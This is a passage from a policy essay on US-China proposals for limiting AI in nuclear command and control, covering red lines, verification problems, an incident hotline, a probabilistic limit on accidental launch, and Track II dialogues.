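A common text would still be hard to write. Russia told the United Nations in 2024 that it opposed putting terms such as "meaningful human control" into international agreements, because international law does not clearly define them. Negotiators would probably settle on wording close to the Biden-Xi sentence. That would involve more countries but still not cover AI used for warning and advice.

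Sun also proposes that China and the United States agree on detailed rules for assessing and controlling risks, including red lines. Sun considers a total ban on AI in NC3 unrealistic. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University also lists red lines in nuclear command among the subjects for the two countries to discuss.

Such rules could, for example, forbid software from issuing a launch order, from declaring that an attack is under way on the evidence of one sensor, or from ranking nuclear options for a leader. The first rule would require little of either government, because both already claim to follow it. The third would have changed the example above, but it would also be the easiest to break in secret, since a staff officer could consult an ordinary chatbot.

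The main objection is that compliance would be hard to verify. Neither country will let the other inspect its command software, and even if they did, either could change the software overnight after an inspection. Cai adds that China would not accept rules for assessing risk or compliance that the United States had defined alone. There is also no clear boundary between AI and the older software that has processed warning data for decades.

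Some red lines concern what a state does to another state's systems, and these may be easier to monitor. In September 2026 a group of American and Chinese security experts proposed protecting nuclear systems and requiring human control over major cyberattacks, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Autonomous AI threats leave US and China minutes to prevent nuclear crisis*. A state could never observe how the other side prepares its president's briefing, but it might notice an AI agent inside its own nuclear network. It might still not know who sent the agent, or whether anyone did.

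The experts also proposed a hotline for incidents involving autonomous AI, and the incident channel that the governments agreed on a week later could serve that purpose. Whether it will depends largely on details that were still undecided. *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a commentary from the Chinese state media account 玉渊谭天, lists these: which incidents to report, how quickly, what information to share and what should happen if a country fails to report.

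Lonergan classes the dialogue and the channel as confidence-building measures because they have no enforcement or verification. Such measures are voluntary steps that make rivals more transparent to each other. They would work only if the other side responded. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from the US defence secretary.

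The American government may not want much more than this. *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that in September Trump said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve the US lead. In November Bessent expected the dialogue to cover testing advanced models before release and "keeping human judgment firmly in command of this technology", but neither topic necessarily includes nuclear command.

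### A numerical limit on accidental launch

Alice Saltini and Yanliang Pan proposed a different approach in 2024, modelled on the regulation of nuclear power plants. Nuclear states would agree on a maximum yearly probability of accidental launch. Each could use whatever software it wanted, as long as its whole system stayed below the limit. This avoids the argument over what counts as AI and permits software that makes warning more reliable.

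The difficulty is proving that a system meets the limit. Let *r* be the maximum yearly probability. To show from experience alone, with 95 per cent confidence, that the true figure is below *r*, a state would need about

3 ÷ *r*

years without an accidental launch. If *r* were one in a million, that would be three million years. Engineers would have to estimate the risk of each part and combine the results.

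In an invented example, satellites raise one false alarm every ten years, radar wrongly confirms one in 1,000 of these, and leaders act on one in 100 of the confirmed alarms. The yearly risk is

1/10 × 1/1,000 × 1/100,

or one in a million. But suppose that a single AI program now interprets both the satellite and the radar data and always makes the same mistake with both. The radar check becomes worthless, and the risk rises to one in 1,000 even though no sensor has become less accurate. If officers also trust the program more than they trusted the old equipment, the last fraction rises as well.

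This calculation could help a government find such shared faults in its own system. It is much less convincing as a treaty limit, because each state would compute its own result from secret data. It would also miss the earlier example of the president and the one-page summary. That launch was deliberate, so whether it counted as an accident would depend on how the treaty defined one.

### The Brookings-Tsinghua dialogue

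Some of this discussion takes place in Track II meetings. The Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, and Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy have run a dialogue on AI and national security since 2019. In 2024 it produced a glossary of AI terms. This is a modest result but a useful one, because the two governments could not apply a rule about "human control" if they meant different things by it.

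In Brookings' *Advancing human control of military AI*, an American and a Chinese author discuss steps the two countries could take on acceptable uses of AI in national security. Xiao Qian, deputy director of the Tsinghua centre, has also argued for narrow cooperation. She proposes technical exchanges on safety testing, talks about terminology, and joint or parallel exercises built around AI scenarios. Parallel exercises let each side study its own weaknesses without revealing them.

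No known source lists Yao as a participant. She would be a plausible one, given her years in the nuclear dialogue in Beijing and Hawaii, but the subject of those earlier meetings is not evidence that she joined this one.

### How the official positions compare with Yao's

There is no evidence that Yao influenced any of these statements, and her remarks resemble them only in part.

Yao's warning that machines make war easier to start is based on casualties, and it applies even when a human gives the order. A leader who sends uncrewed ships to blockade an island has made a human decision, which would satisfy the understanding Bessent described, but using machines could still make war easier to start. China's 2021 position paper comes closer to her concern because it mentions escalation, but the risk it describes is miscalculation, which is different from her point about casualties.

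Yao has argued at length about when a state may use nuclear weapons, while the 2024 statement concerns who decides. These questions are independent. A president could order a nuclear first strike with full human control, and the United States has never adopted a no-first-use pledge. A state could also adopt no first use and still let software decide whether it was under nuclear attack. Yao is not known to have said whether a person must make that decision.

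Yao's proposals most resemble the newer ones in their treatment of cyberattacks. Her 2021 essay suggested that China and the United States discuss preventing cyberattacks on NC3, and the experts who wrote in September 2026 wanted to protect the same systems. The official statements on human control include no such commitment. The similarity is weak evidence that Yao influenced the newer proposals, because many nuclear specialists had warned of this danger before 2021.

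Yao would probably disagree with supporters of detailed red lines about openness. She has defended some secrecy as necessary for a small nuclear force, but rules on warning software or a numerical limit would mean little to the other side without disclosure. A pledge covering only the final decision requires no such disclosure, which may be one reason both governments could accept it.

The two governments have also begun to use "strategic stability", one of Yao's main terms, much more loosely. In Shenzhen they agreed to draw up an action plan for a "constructive China-U.S. relationship of strategic stability". According to the Chinese account, the meeting covered trade, drugs, migration and Taiwan. This usage is even broader than the Chinese one Yao described in 2020, and a plan with that title could leave out nuclear weapons.
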